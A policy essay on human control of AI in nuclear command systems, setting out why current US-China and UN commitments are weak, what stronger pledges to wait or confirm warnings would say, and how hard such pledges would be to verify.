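| Statement of November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two summaries |
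| Resolution 80/23 | 118 states, none of the five | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China | Major military operations, in the American account | Officials' accounts of a meeting |

### Ten seconds of human control

Suppose software merges data from a country's warning sensors, reports that an attack is 99% likely and recommends a launch. The president reads the recommendation and approves it ten seconds later. A person has made the decision, so the country has kept to the 2024 statement and to Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding. It could also claim to have met the Assembly's demand, since the resolution doesn't define "control" or "oversight".

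None of these texts requires the president to wait, ask a second official, or check whether radar has confirmed the satellite's report. Even Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, would arguably have met the 2024 standard, because an official in a bunker still had to decide to launch. The standard does usefully rule out a fully automatic version, though few governments have shown any wish to build one.

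AI is more likely to be used in the steps that inform a launch decision than in the decision itself. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps to interpret large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that nuclear uses have had lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. These claims are compatible, since a command can use AI heavily for analysis without giving it any part in launching weapons. The 2024 statement does not cover analysis.

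Bad analysis can be dangerous even if people make every decision. The article in War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. It gives few details, so it is hard to judge how close the two countries came to war. Requiring a human to decide would not protect against such a report unless that person also had to check it.

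### What a stronger promise would have to say

A promise to wait has to name the event or the time that ends the wait. In plain words, it could read:

> If our sensors report an attack, we will not launch nuclear weapons until people have confirmed a nuclear explosion on our territory or an ally's. No computer's assessment can shorten this wait.

A promise to confirm has to state how many people must agree, what evidence they must see and what happens if time runs out:

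> Until people have confirmed a nuclear explosion, an order to launch in response to a warning is valid only if two different kinds of sensor have reported the attack over separate lines. Two officials must read both reports and record their agreement separately. An AI system's assessment does not count as a sensor report or an official's agreement. If any of these requirements is unmet when time runs out, we will not launch.

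A government that rejects both could still promise a minimum time, such as five minutes, between when an official receives the sensor reports and when that official may approve a launch. A five-minute minimum would use up most of the eight minutes the president has in Blair's timeline for land-based missiles. For missiles from a nearby submarine, it would rule out a launch before impact.

Each draft needs a notice period, because otherwise a government could withdraw from it during an alarm. Neither covers a leader who strikes first because an enemy seems to be preparing an attack. Covering that case would take a separate promise about first use.

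The United States could most easily accept the part about sensors, since its procedure already calls for evidence from two kinds of sensor. Requiring two officials to approve a launch on warning would end the president's sole authority to order one. Waiting for an explosion before launching would mean giving up the option to launch under attack, which successive administrations have insisted on keeping.

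### What another country could check

Software is very hard to verify. A government could show foreign inspectors a program that enforces a five-minute wait, but the inspectors could not know whether the same program would run in a crisis. Inspectors who learned enough to be sure might also learn how to attack the command network. Vaddi says that each country closely guards how it builds AI into its forces.

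Internal procedures are no easier to verify. A rule may require two officials to read the sensor reports, but outsiders cannot listen to the emergency call to check whether they did. Other countries can observe some evidence of whether a government is keeping its promise, but the government can manipulate most of it.

| What others can observe | What it could show | How a government could mislead them |
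|---|---|---|
| Exercises | How long crews wait and whether a second official takes part | By staging careful exercises for foreign observers |
| Notices of test launches | Whether notices are accurate and arrive on time | By sending honest notices until a false one is useful |
| An incident channel | Whether anyone answers, and how quickly | By reporting only harmless incidents |
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | That nobody can launch those missiles quickly | By keeping other warheads hidden and ready |

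Physically separating warheads from their delivery systems is the strongest evidence because it delays a launch whatever the software recommends. If crews need a day to fit the warheads, a president who mistakenly approves a launch in ten seconds still has a day to discover the error. Separation is also the most demanding measure, and it risks a race to put weapons back on alert.

Exercises provide weaker evidence. If a country skipped the required wait in one exercise out of five, an observer who saw ten exercises chosen at random would have an 89% chance of catching at least one violation. But the host would probably choose which exercises to show, and a country that waits during exercises might still skip the wait in a real alarm.

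The incident channel is easy to test, since either side can send a routine message and time the reply. It is harder to test whether a government would report a serious incident promptly. A government might need days to trace a failure in its own systems, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face breach, so the channel's rules should allow it to report an incident before it knows the cause.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Like a timer that an AI model can't access, a firebreak is a sensible way for a country to protect itself, but other countries would have trouble confirming that either one was switched on.

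Verification matters less for these agreements than for limits on weapons. A country that reduces its arsenal while its rival cheats may end up weaker, but checking warnings carefully makes a country safer from its own mistakes even if its rival doesn't do the same, provided that the country can still retaliate after an attack. The rival's beliefs still matter, though. If Chinese leaders think that American officials will approve whatever a machine recommends, they have more reason to keep their missiles ready to fire.

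### The case for voluntary measures

According to the article in War on the Rocks, the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several during the Cold War. In 1972 they agreed on ways to avoid incidents between their ships, and in 1987 they set up centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. In 2013 the centres' role expanded to cover cyber crises.

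Such measures are attractive because they don't restrict the technology. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, yet he agreed to the incident channel at the same meeting. Governments can also start using a channel much sooner than they could negotiate a treaty. If a government departs from agreed practices, that may be an early warning of trouble.

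Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Negotiation can also become an end in itself, as the article acknowledges. A president who approves a launch in ten seconds has no time to call Beijing first, so a communication channel works best alongside a rule that requires waiting before a launch.

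### Why nuclear states resist broader texts

One reason is that they want AI in their warning systems. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning and detection. He would restrict only the decision to use the weapons. He has a good case, since software that rejects false tracks could prevent false alarms, but this is not a good argument against resolution 80/23, which allows AI in these systems as long as people keep control. A government might still worry that "oversight" of a whole network would require a person to supervise every automatic step in processing sensor data, which would be impossible.

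The resolution also links the subject to disarmament. The Assembly began by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and said its demand applies "pending" that elimination. States that plan to keep their weapons for decades may have objected to this as much as to anything about AI. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

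Rivalry makes governments wary of any binding limit. According to the article in War on the Rocks, they would struggle to detect cheating, don't want to reveal what their systems can do, and don't yet know which military uses of AI will be valuable. These objections are strong against a cap on military AI but weaker against a promise to wait or seek confirmation before responding to a warning, because each country could still build any analysis software it liked.

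China has another reason for avoiding three-way nuclear talks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) restates the Chinese view that such negotiations are neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. That is a reasonable objection to a treaty limiting warhead numbers, but a rule about checking warnings doesn't depend on how many warheads a country has. However, a smaller arsenal makes waiting riskier if Chinese leaders doubt that enough of it would survive a first strike. They might therefore find it easier to promise to confirm a warning than to promise to wait for an explosion.
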